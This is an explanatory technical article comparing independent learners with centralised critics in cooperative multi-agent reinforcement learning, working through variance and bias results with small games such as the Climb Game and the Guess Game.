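# Independent Learners and Centralised Critics in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning under Partial Observability

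## The setting and the two ways of training

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (robots, game characters or other programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error to do a task together. For example, two robots might have to lift a long box, each standing at one end with its own camera. The box goes up if both lift at the same moment and tips if only one does. Neither robot receives the other's camera picture, and they can't communicate once they are at work.

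One way to train them is to let each robot learn from its own camera, its own actions and the reward, and treat the other robot as part of the environment. An agent that learns this way is an independent learner. The other way adds a centralised critic. A critic is a learned estimate of future reward, which the training program uses to judge an agent's actions. A centralised critic takes in information from both robots, or the true position of the box. The engineers discard it after training, and each robot then acts on its own camera alone, just as an independent learner would.

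The second way belongs to a family called centralised training for decentralised execution, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes as the most common approach in the field. Methods in this family need a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, where the extra information is available. Robots that have to learn while they work, without such a phase, can only learn independently.

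### The model

The state is the true situation at one moment, including where the box lies, how far it tilts, and where both pairs of arms are. Each robot receives only an observation, here its camera image. A single image may not show whether the partner was already reaching a second ago, so memory helps. An agent's history is its sequence of observations and actions so far, and the joint history is all the agents' histories together. A policy is a rule that turns a history into an action, or into a probability for each action. Some published methods use policies that react only to the latest observation, which Amato warns can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

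The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Formally it is a tuple

$$\big(\mathbb{I},\ \mathbb{S},\ \{\mathbb{A}_i\},\ \{\mathbb{O}_i\},\ T,\ R,\ O,\ \mathcal{H},\ \gamma\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathbb{A}_i$ and $\mathbb{O}_i$ are the sets of actions and observations for agent $i$. At each step all agents act at once, and their actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The state then changes from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the team receives one reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, and the function $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. The task lasts $\mathcal{H}$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

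A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy per agent. Each agent acts only on its own history $h_i$ and cannot confer with the others, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action probabilities, $\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$.

Finding the best joint policy by search is infeasible except in tiny cases. Suppose each robot has two actions and two observations. Over five steps it can encounter 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation histories, so it has $2^{31}$, about two billion, deterministic policies, and the pair has $2^{62}$ joint policies. The finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. This difficulty is why researchers are interested in methods that improve a policy a little at a time.

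A partially observable Markov game replaces the common reward $R$ with a separate reward $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$ for each agent. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the $R_i$ are equal. Suppose each robot earns a point when the box goes up but loses some reward for the battery charge it uses. Both robots do better if the box goes up, but each does better still if the other takes the heavy end. Such rewards are partly aligned, meaning that the agents' interests coincide on some outcomes and conflict on others.

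The designer must then decide what counts as success. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe settings where each agent pursues its own return and others where the aim is to raise the agents' average reward. To pursue the second aim, a designer can give every agent a team reward, usually the sum of the individual rewards, which turns the problem back into a Dec-POMDP. If the number of agents is fixed, the sum and the average rank joint policies in the same order.

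### The policy gradient and two uses of a critic

Most of the methods in question adjust a policy by its gradient. The robot tries an action, the training program works out how good the result was, and it then shifts the policy's parameters so that a good action becomes more probable in that situation and a bad one less. In symbols, for agent $i$ with parameters $\psi_i$,

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,W\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\big].$$

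$J$ is the expected return of the whole joint policy. The term after $W$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more probable, and the weight $W$ says how far to move and whether forwards or backwards. (The formula leaves out a discounting factor, as most implementations do.)

The simplest choice for $W$ is the return that followed the action. It is correct on average but very noisy, since bad luck or a partner's mistake may follow a good action. A critic replaces this return with a learned estimate, and there are two ways to use one.

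An action-value critic estimates $Q$, the expected return after a given action if everyone then follows the current policies. Its estimate can serve directly as the weight: $W=Q$. A state-value critic estimates $V$, the expected return before the agent acts, and $V$ serves as a baseline. The weight is then the advantage, $Q-V$, or how much better than the baseline the action did. (Despite its name, a state value need not take the true state as input; it can equally be the value of a history.) In practice the program rarely needs a separate $Q$ for this, because the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation can stand in for it:

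$$W = r+\gamma V(h')-V(h).$$

Suppose the critic values the present history at 4. The robot reaches for the handle, receives no reward yet, and arrives at a history the critic values at 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the advantage is $0 + 0.9 \times 6 - 4 = 1.4$, so reaching becomes more likely. The advantage also trains the critic, whose estimate of 4 was evidently a little low.

Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the same baseline.

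### Five schemes and the named algorithms

The formula doesn't specify what information the critic receives. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) sets out five combinations of critic and actor, the usual term for a policy trained with a critic. Bold letters in the table stand for all agents together.

| Scheme | What the critic sees | What the actor sees | Named algorithms |
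|---|---|---|---|
| Local critic | One agent's history: $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ or $V_i(h_i)$ | Its own history | IPPO; independent Q-learning, which has no separate actor |
| Joint-history critic | All agents' histories: $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ or $V(\mathbf{h})$ | Its own history | COMA, where the true state is unavailable |
| State critic | The true state only: $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ or $V(s)$ | Its own history | COMA, where the state is available; MADDPG; MAPPO as first published |
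| History-state critic | Both: $Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})$ or $V(\mathbf{h},s)$ | Its own history | Some variants of MAPPO |
| Fully joint controller | All agents' histories: $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ | All agents' histories | Joint actor-critic |

The fully joint controller treats the team as a single agent, so it needs unrestricted communication while the team works. The other four methods produce policies that each robot can run alone. With accurate estimates, the local and joint-history critics give the same expected gradient, while a critic that sees only the state can be biased. The table's categories are not clear-cut, because several of the original papers pair these critics with actors that use only the latest observation.

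Independent Q-learning is the oldest of the named methods. Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) used it as the benchmark in a study of simulated hunters that chase prey around a grid, each with a limited field of view. Every hunter keeps its own table of action values and usually takes the action with the highest value. After each step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of its best next action. Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* later distinguished learners that ignore the other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions.

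Two groups introduced the modern centralised critic at about the same time. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) for continuous actions such as steering. MADDPG trains one centralised critic per agent, so the agents' rewards may differ or even conflict. In the simplest version, each critic receives every agent's current observation and action, and it can also receive state information. The table follows Lyu and colleagues in listing MADDPG among the state critics. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, which uses a single critic for a team with one shared reward, and tested it on small battles in the video game StarCraft.

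Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one and stops rewarding further change once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, so that one lucky batch of data cannot change the policy drastically. Amato traces IPPO to de Witt and colleagues in 2020 and MAPPO to Yu and colleagues in 2022. Both use the same update, but IPPO computes the advantage with a local critic and MAPPO with a centralised one.

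### Shifting partners, shared rewards and shared networks

To an independent learner, the environment seems to change as its partner learns, a problem called non-stationarity. In the box example, the robots score 10 points if both lift, −2 if only one does, and 0 if both wait. When the partner lifts one time in ten, lifting is worth −0.8 on average and waiting −0.2, so waiting is better. When the partner lifts nine times in ten, lifting is worth 8.8 and waiting −1.8. Only the partner's policy has changed, but an agent that cannot observe its partner's actions cannot tell whether the policy or the box is different. Stored experience also becomes misleading, since old records describe a partner who no longer behaves that way. If the partner's policy were fixed, the robot would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Lowe and colleagues give non-stationarity as a main motive for the centralised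 critic, because the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and everyone's actions, stay the same however the policies change. But the return after that step still depends on how the agents will act later, so a centralised critic also has to keep up with changing policies.

A shared reward creates the problem of credit assignment, because the team's score does not show what each agent contributed. Suppose each robot lifts half the time, so that the expected score is 1.5. If robot A lifts and robot B waits, the team scores −2. An advantage computed from the team's score alone is −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 for both robots, although A did its part. The problem gets worse as the team grows. If ten robots each lift half the time and the team is rewarded only when all ten lift, about one attempt in a thousand is rewarded. Lowe and colleagues state a similar proposition, in which the chance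 that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$ for $N$ agents.

An older remedy, difference rewards, pays each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned had that agent taken some default action. This normally takes extra simulations and a sensible choice of default. COMA gets a similar comparison from its critic. For each agent it holds the others' actions fixed and subtracts the average value over that agent's own possible actions:

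$$A_i = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ means the actions of everyone else. In the failed attempt, A's baseline is the average of −2 (lift) and 0 (wait), so its advantage is −1. B's baseline is the average of 10 and −2, so its advantage is −6, and most of the blame lands on the robot that waited. A local action-value critic would treat A's lift differently again. It averages over what B might have done, values lifting at 4, and gives A an advantage of +2.5 even in the attempt that failed. Foerster and colleagues also made the comparison cheap to compute. Their network takes the other agents' actions as input and puts out one value for each of the agent's own actions, so a team of five with ten actions each needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

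Parameter sharing means using one network for all the agents' policies, or for all their critics, and training it on everyone's data. The agents can still behave differently, because each feeds in its own history and often an identifying number. Tan had already tried this with simulated hunters, and found that two hunters updating a single policy learned faster than two with separate policies and reached the same final performance. Sharing is easiest when all agents have the same actions and observations, though researchers have also applied it to mixed teams. Researchers disagree about whether agents that share parameters are still independent learners. Foerster and colleagues call their shared-network comparison method independent, because its critic still estimates the value of one agent's own history and action. Amato counts any such pooling as centralised training, since robots learning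 separately in the field could not do it, and he points out that the standard versions of IPPO share parameters. When MAPPO shares them too, comparing the two methods tests the effect of the critic's input, but doesn't show how well agents would do if they learned entirely separately.

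## Theory: what a centralised critic changes in the learning signal

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) show mathematically, in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that a local critic and a joint-history critic push each agent's policy in the same direction on average if their estimates are exact. The two critics differ in how widely single updates scatter around that average. A centralised critic gives the training program more information about each attempt, and earlier papers had credited such critics, mostly on intuition, with easier coordination, steadier training and lower variance. The 2021 analysis found that these benefits don't follow from centralising the critic.

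### Why the expected gradient is the same

In the box example, the local critic's value of 4 for robot A's lift is the average of the joint-history critic's two values, 10 and −2. The same relation holds in any Dec-POMDP. Averaging the joint value over everything agent $i$ cannot observe gives the local value:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\,\big].$$

The average is over the teammates' histories, weighted by their probability given $h_i$, and over the teammates' actions, weighted by their current policies. Lyu and colleagues prove this using the Bellman equation, which sets each value equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They show that the averaged joint value satisfies the local critic's Bellman equation and that this equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1.

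The gradient result follows in two lines. Write $u_i=\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ for the direction term in the policy gradient, usually called the score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,u_i\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]\,u_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,u_i\big].$$

The first step groups the attempts by agent $i$'s history and action. The score depends only on these, so it is constant within a group and only $Q$ needs averaging. The second step replaces that average with the local value. The left-hand side is the gradient with a joint-history critic, and the right-hand side is the gradient of an independent learner.

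Both methods therefore average over the teammates. A local critic does this while it learns its values, whereas with a joint-history critic the averaging happens in the policy, over many conflicting updates.

With exact expected gradients, both methods would make the same updates from the same starting policies and end with the same policies. In practice, both estimate these gradients from samples. Lyu and colleagues argue that, under fairly mild conditions, each method still converges to a local optimum, but the two may reach different optima because their sampled gradients are distributed differently.

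The equality is useful because each robot will have to act from its own camera, and a gradient that favoured behaviour requiring both cameras would train it to do something it cannot do. But the equality also means that a joint-history critic cannot, on average, help agents escape the poor solutions where independent learners get stuck.

### The Climb Game

Claus and Boutilier's Climb Game is a small example of such a trap. Two agents each make a single choice among three actions, without observing anything, and both receive the score in the table.

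| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both take their first action. Suppose they begin by choosing at random, with equal probabilities. Agent 1's local critic averages each column:

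$$Q_1(\text{first})=\tfrac{11-30+0}{3}=-\tfrac{19}{3},\quad Q_1(\text{second})=\tfrac{-30+7+0}{3}=-\tfrac{23}{3},\quad Q_1(\text{third})=\tfrac{0+6+5}{3}=\tfrac{11}{3}.$$

Agent 2's critic averages over the rows and gets −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. Each agent's third action has the highest estimated value, so both agents shift away from the action that could earn 11.

A joint-history critic represents the whole payoff table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries its first action, the update is weighted by 11 only if agent 2 also chose its first action in that attempt. Otherwise the weight is −30 or 0, and over many attempts the weights again average −19/3.

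A softmax policy has one adjustable preference per action and turns higher preferences into higher probabilities. The expected gradient for a preference is the action's probability times the amount by which the action's value exceeds the average. The average over all nine cells is −31/9, so agent 1's three preferences receive gradients of about −0.96, −1.41 and +2.37, and agent 2's receive −0.96, −0.74 and +1.70. These gradients are the same whichever of the two critics supplies the weights.

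If agent 2 divides its remaining choices evenly, agent 1 would prefer its first action only if agent 2 already chose its own first action in more than about 65% of attempts. The corresponding threshold for agent 2 is about 61%. Both agents start at 33%, and the first updates move them further from these thresholds. Researchers call the result a shadowed equilibrium, in which agents settle on a poor but stable joint behaviour because the best action looks bad until the partner also takes it.

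In training runs by Lyu and colleagues, both kinds of critic led the agents to the pair of third actions, worth 5. That pair is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise the score to 6 by switching to its second action. Agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. From there, neither agent can improve the score alone, and if either switched to its first action, the score would fall to −30.

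A fully joint controller avoids this problem because it chooses among nine pairs of actions. It can raise the probability of the pair with reward 11 without also raising the probability of the pairs with reward −30. Agents that choose their actions separately can't do this, however accurately the critic values each pair.

### Joint action values make the updates noisier

The two methods have the same average update, but their updates can differ in variance, the average squared distance of single updates from that average. Lyu and colleagues prove that the variance is at least as high when updates are weighted by the joint $Q$ as when they are weighted by the local $Q_i$.

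Consider any one parameter of agent $i$'s policy, and let $u$ be the corresponding component of the score. The two updates, $Qu$ and $Q_iu$, have the same mean, so their variances differ only by the difference in their mean squares:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Qu)-\mathrm{Var}(Q_iu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[u^2\big(\mathbb{E}[Q^2\mid h_i,a_i]-Q_i^2\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[u^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid h_i,a_i)\big]\ \ge 0.$$

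The last step uses the averaging result. Because $Q_i$ is the mean of $Q$ given $h_i$ and $a_i$, the expression in round brackets is the variance of $Q$ around that mean. Neither a square nor a variance can be negative, so the inequality holds for every parameter, and therefore for the total. The two variances are equal only when the teammates' histories and actions make no difference to the value, or in cases where the score is zero anyway. (The 2021 proof by Lyu and colleagues claimed the inequality for every entry of the covariance matrix. That goes too far, because the product of two different score components can be negative. The later proof covers only the variances.)

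The Morning Game is a second small example of the effect. Agent 1 chooses pickles or cereal for breakfast while agent 2 chooses vodka or milk. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, the local critic's value for cereal is always 1.5, while the joint critic's value is 3 when agent 2 chooses milk and 0 when it chooses vodka. For pickles, the local critic's value is always 0.5, while the joint critic's value is 0 with milk and 1 with vodka.

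With a softmax policy, the score for the cereal preference is ½ after cereal and −½ after pickles. The local critic produces updates of 0.75 and −0.25, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. The joint critic produces updates of 1.5, 0, −0.5 and 0, with the same mean but a variance of 0.5625. A program using the joint critic would therefore need 2.25 times as many attempts to estimate the gradient as precisely.

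All the extra noise in the Morning Game comes from the teammate's actions, since there is nothing to observe. Where agents do observe something, their histories add noise too, and the law of total variance separates the two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid h_i,a_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid\mathbf{h},a_i)\mid h_i,a_i\big]}_{\text{teammates' actions}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\mathbf{h},a_i]\mid h_i,a_i\big)}_{\text{teammates' histories}}.$$

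The first term, which Lyu and colleagues call multi-action variance, comes from teammates' choice of actions when everyone's history is fixed. The second, multi-observation variance, comes from differences in the histories after averaging over those actions. Their thought experiment contains only multi-observation variance. An agent earns $r$ if its action matches a random binary observation that only its partner receives, and loses $r$ if it doesn't. The local value is 0 for both actions, but the joint value is $r$ or $-r$ with equal probability, so its variance is $r^2$.

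If the teammates' policies become deterministic during training, their actions follow from their histories and the first term disappears. The second term remains as long as the agents' different observations matter to the return.

### When the critic is a baseline

The variance theorem applies to updates weighted directly by a critic's estimate of $Q$. Lyu and colleagues point out that most practical implementations don't do this, and the algorithms in their appendix use a state-value baseline, as IPPO and MAPPO do. With such a baseline, the variance comparison gives a different result.

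In the Morning Game under random play, the average score is 1. Before the agents act, IPPO's local critic estimates the return from one empty history and MAPPO's centralised critic estimates it from two, so with exact critics both values are 1. Both methods therefore compute an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2 after cereal and milk, and 0 − 1 = −1 after cereal and vodka. Exact critics also give IPPO and MAPPO identical advantages on every attempt in the Climb Game, where both baselines are −31/9, and in any other one-step game without observations. If their training runs differ in these games, the cause must be something else, such as errors in the learned critics or different random numbers.

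The local method has lost its advantage because the weight now contains the actual reward, which depends on the partner's choice. An exact local $Q_i$ averages over that choice, but subtracting a $V$ baseline doesn't remove its effect because the baseline is fixed before anyone acts.

The expected gradients are still equal. Given the agent's own history, its action is independent of what its teammates have observed. The joint baseline $V(\mathbf{h})$ therefore averages to the local baseline $V_i(h_i)$ whichever action the agent takes, so both methods subtract the same amount on average.

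A difference in variance can appear once the teammates have histories. Fix agent $i$'s history and action, and suppose that both methods use the full return. Let $Q$ now stand for $Q(\mathbf{h},a_i)$, the expected return given all histories and this agent's action, and let $V$ stand for $V(\mathbf{h})$. The local baseline is then a constant and leaves all the variation in $Q$ untouched. The joint baseline changes the variance from $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ to

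$$\mathrm{Var}(Q-V)=\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_V^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_V,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of $Q$ and $V$ across the teammates' histories and $\rho$ is their correlation. This is smaller than $\sigma_Q^2$ exactly when

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

Suppose robot B's camera shows whether the box is empty or full, robot A's does not, and the team earns 6 points more for a full box whatever A does. A local baseline for A can only include the average bonus, so luck with the boxes makes A's actions look better or worse than they were. A joint baseline includes the actual bonus. A full box raises $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount, so the joint baseline removes this noise completely.

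### Teammates outside the learner's control

This condition comes from McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. In ad hoc teamwork, the learning program controls some members of a team, and the others follow fixed policies that it doesn't know. The number and type of these outside teammates change from one episode to the next. The paper compares a critic that receives the histories of all the learner's own agents with one that also receives the outside teammates' histories. Both critics are centralised over the learner's own agents, so the experiments don't compare local critics with centralised ones. The algebra still applies to that comparison, because its only requirement is that the learner's actions don't depend on the histories added to the baseline.

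The full formula has one more term, for the difference in variance between the two estimates of the return. This term is zero if both methods use the actual return. If they replace later rewards with their own critics' predictions, it can be positive or negative. McAlinden and colleagues concentrate on the baseline.

The worked example has two agents under the learner's control and four outside teammates. Each of the six picks 0 or 1 at every step, and the team earns 1 point if all six agree. At the start of each episode, the outside teammates become one of two types with equal probability. In the first type, each teammate picks 0 with probability 0.9; in the second, each picks 1 with probability 0.75. The learner's two agents both pick 0 with probability 0.8 and both pick 1 with probability 0.2.

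If the pair plays two zeros, the chance of a point is $0.9^4=0.656$ with the first type and $0.25^4=0.004$ with the second. Before the pair acts, the expected score for the step is 0.525 with the first type and 0.066 with the second, or 0.296 on average. A critic without the outside histories always subtracts 0.296. A critic with those histories can distinguish the types, so it subtracts 0.525 or 0.066. For the action of two zeros, this lowers the variance of the advantage from 0.221 to 0.124.

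The paper also gives a counterexample, which reverses the pair's habits so that it plays two zeros only one time in five. Two zeros now succeed with the type of teammate with which the pair usually does badly, and the joint baseline moves the wrong way. The variance is still 0.221 without the outside histories. With them, it rises to 0.281 according to the paper, or to about 0.265 if the terms the paper lists are added up.

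A joint baseline can help with an agent's common actions but hurt with its rare ones. When an action has probability close to 1, $V$ is almost equal to $Q$ for that action, so the two must vary together. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the benefit usually outweighs the harm, because most of the actions in an average over many attempts are common ones.

They also trained two existing algorithms with PPO, using each kind of critic in turn. MAT runs all the learner's agents from a single transformer network, while in POAM each agent also learns to model its teammates. In the coordination game just described, agents trained with the joint critic reached a near-optimal policy much faster. The second task was a grid-world hunt in which one agent can catch a hare, a stag takes at least two, and a failed attempt on a stag loses the team points. MAT earned an average of 0.20 to 0.50 more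 with the joint critic alongside all four types of outside teammate, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, POAM earned 0.54 to 1.00 more with the joint critic alongside five types of teammate, and all five differences were significant. MAT showed no significant difference in that battle. Across the three tasks, the joint critic never did worse overall.

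These results are good evidence that the additional histories help in this setting, but weaker evidence about why. The experiments didn't measure gradient variance, and a critic with information about which teammates are present may simply predict returns more accurately. McAlinden and colleagues say that they have not proved their conjecture or connected lower advantage variance to faster learning.

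### The Guess Game

Another difficulty with the conjecture is that an average that weights each action by its frequency can miss most of the noise in the gradient. This is because the policy changes in proportion to the advantage times the score, and rare actions have large scores.

The Guess Game, another example from Lyu and colleagues, is small enough to show this exactly. Two agents each receive a random private observation, 1 or 2, and then choose action 1 or 2. The team earns 10 if each agent's action matches the other's observation, −10 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither agent can know the other's observation, so every policy earns 0 on average. The expected gradient is therefore zero, and any change in the policy is noise.

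The score splits into two parts, one for each agent's guess, with +5 for a match and −5 for a miss. If both agents act at random, a joint $Q$ has a variance of 50 given A's observation and action, half from B's observation and half from B's action. The local value is 0 only if the partner chooses both actions equally often, although the paper gives it as 0 for any combination of policies.

Suppose instead that both agents play action 1 with probability 0.9, whatever they observe, and that A has observed a 1. B's action matches A's observation nine times in ten, so B's part of the score averages 4 and has a variance of 9. A's own guess is right half the time whichever action it takes, so A's part averages 0 and has a variance of 25. The local baseline is 4, and the one-sample advantage, meaning the score of a single attempt minus the baseline, has a variance of 34 after either action. If A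 has observed a 2 instead, the averages change sign and the variances stay the same.

The joint baseline also depends on B's observation. For A's part, it includes +4 if B has observed a 1, because A will probably match it, and −4 if B has observed a 2.

- After the common action, A's part is +5 when the baseline includes +4, and −5 when it includes −4. What remains is 1 or −1, with a variance of 1. Adding B's 9 gives 10.
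- After the rare action, A's part is −5 when the baseline includes +4, and +5 when it includes −4. What remains is −9 or 9, with a variance of 81, and B's 9 brings it to 90.

McAlinden's condition explains both results. Across B's observations, $\sigma_Q$ is 5 and $\sigma_V$ is 4, so the condition requires a correlation above 0.4. The correlation is +1 after the common action and −1 after the rare one.

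If a softmax policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, the score for that action's preference is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 after action 1 and −0.9 after the rare action. Squaring these scores gives the weights for the gradient.

| | Share of attempts | Squared score | Variance with local baseline | Variance with joint baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common action | 0.9 | 0.01 | 34 | 10 |
| Rare action | 0.1 | 0.81 | 34 | 90 |
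| **Advantage, averaged over attempts** | | | **34** | **18** |
| **Gradient** | | | **3.06** | **7.38** |

The joint baseline almost halves the average variance of the advantage but more than doubles the variance of the gradient. This happens because the gradient of a two-action softmax policy effectively reverses the weights of the actions. The common action, taken in nine tenths of the attempts, gets one tenth of the weight, and the rare action gets the rest. In this game, the joint baseline lowers the advantage variance and raises the gradient variance at every bias except an even split. If $m$ is the difference between the two action probabilities (here 0.8), A's part of the average advantage variance falls from 25 to $25(1-m^2)$, while its weighted contribution to the gradient variance rises by a factor of $1+3m^2$.

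The coordination game with four outside teammates behaves the same way. If a single softmax chooses between two zeros and two ones, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the joint baseline lowers the average advantage variance from about 0.204 to 0.151 but raises the gradient variance from about 0.026 to 0.039. Yet the joint critic learned faster in experiments on this game, so the variance of a single update at one fixed policy can't fully explain learning speed.

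Joint baselines can still help. In the example with the full and empty boxes, the bonus didn't depend on A's action, so subtracting it reduces the noise after both common and rare actions. A joint baseline's effect depends on whether the teammates' histories change the value of all the agent's actions together or make one action better and another worse.

### Which algorithms the equality covers

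Centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy gradient when the critics are exact and the data come from the current policies. The critics must also condition on histories, so the result does not cover state critics.

COMA keeps the equality when it uses a joint-history critic, because each agent's baseline does not depend on that agent's own action. COMA therefore has no special way to avoid the problem in the Climb Game. When agent 1 takes its first action, COMA's advantage is about 17.3 if agent 2 takes its first action, −24.3 if it takes its second and −1.7 if it takes its third. The average is −2.9, which equals the local value, −19/3, minus the overall average, −31/9.

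In the Guess Game, COMA would reduce the gradient variance from 7.38 to 6.57 by cancelling B's part of the score, but it can't cancel the noise from B's observation. An exact local $Q_i$ minus a local baseline would be zero on every attempt in this game, which is the ideal signal when there is nothing to learn.

With PPO, the equality is exact only at the start of each round of updates, when the new and old policies are identical and PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Once the action probabilities have changed, PPO drops some samples from the gradient, depending partly on the sign of each sampled advantage. A local and a joint baseline can give the same sample advantages of opposite sign, so IPPO and MAPPO can drop different samples, and their average updates can differ.

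The proof doesn't cover MADDPG, for two reasons. First, MADDPG trains on stored records of earlier play, so its average over the teammates partly reflects policies they no longer use. Second, the proof relies on the score, which MADDPG's actors don't have because they are deterministic. They output an action directly instead of a probability for each action, and their gradient depends on how the critic's output changes with a small change in that action. The theorem also doesn't apply to independent Q-learning, which has no policy gradient.

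### When the critics are still learning

Every comparison so far assumes exact critics, which Lyu and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. In practice, a critic learns from the same attempts as the policies, and its targets change whenever the policies do.

For action values, this favours the joint critic. In the Morning Game, cereal with milk earns 3 every time, so a joint critic can learn that value from a few attempts. A local critic evaluating cereal receives a mixture of 3s and 0s, with a standard deviation of 1.5 under random play, and would need about 225 tries to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.1. The local value of cereal also changes with agent 2's policy, rising from 1.5 to 2.4 if agent 2 goes from choosing milk half the time to choosing it four times in five. None of the joint critic's four values change. In longer tasks the joint values change too, but Lyu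 and colleagues still expect centralised critics to cope better, at least in teams of moderate size.

The comparison between local and centralised critics is less one-sided for state values. In the Morning Game, IPPO's and MAPPO's critics learn the same average from the same rewards. When agents receive observations, a joint-history critic can explain some of the variation in the return that a local critic must treat as noise, but it has far more histories to learn about. With two possible observations per step, a robot has 16 possible observation histories after four observations. A pair of robots has 256 joint histories, and a team of ten has about a trillion. A neural network doesn't have to learn each of these separately, but a joint-history critic's input still grows with the team, while a local critic's stays the same size. With local critics, identical agents can also share parameters.

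Larger batches average out noise in the updates. In the Guess Game, about 2.4 times as many attempts would make the joint baseline's gradient as steady as the local one's. But larger batches don't remove the error in an out-of-date critic if the program uses that critic's predictions in place of later rewards. Each wrong prediction then enters the agents' updates and the critic's own next targets, where it can cause further errors. A program can avoid this by using the full return and keeping the critic only as a baseline. A wrong estimate then adds noise but no bias, though all the randomness of the later rewards enters the update. Many PPO programs compromise between the critic's predictions and the full return with a parameter, usually written $\lambda$, which runs from 0 (one reward, then the critic's prediction) to 1 (the full return).

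Lyu and colleagues describe the choice between local and joint-history critics as a trade-off between errors in the critic and variance in the policy updates, and expect neither to be better in every case. They suggest starting with local critics when the team is large or when agents' decisions rarely depend on what their teammates have experienced. A joint-history critic is worth its noisier updates when local values are hard to learn, for instance because teammates' policies are changing quickly, and the team is small enough to keep the joint histories manageable.

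## Theory: critics that see the true state when the agents cannot

The true state seems like an ideal input for a critic because it is accurate, usually much shorter than a set of histories, and already available from the simulator. Using it also seems harmless, because the agents act without the critic after training. COMA and MADDPG made state critics popular on this reasoning.

However, the return also depends on what the agents will do, and they choose their actions from their histories. Suppose the robots can find out whether their box is full by tapping it. Tapping a full box doesn't change the state, but the robots will only lift the box properly after they have tapped it. A state value averages over both situations, so it is too low for robots that have tapped the box and too high for robots that haven't. Because the value doesn't rise when they tap, tapping gets no credit.

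Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that state critics can be biased when a single agent learns. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same for teams.

### Same belief, different value

A belief is the probability of each possible state, given a history. A state critic can stand in for a joint-history critic if its values, averaged over the belief, give the correct value of every joint history:

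$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})\mid\mathbf{h}\,\big].$$

The proof that this can fail uses two joint histories that lead to the same belief but to different behaviour. The right-hand side depends on the history only through the belief, so it is the same for both. The left-hand side differs because the agents then act differently and earn different rewards, so the equation can't hold for both histories.

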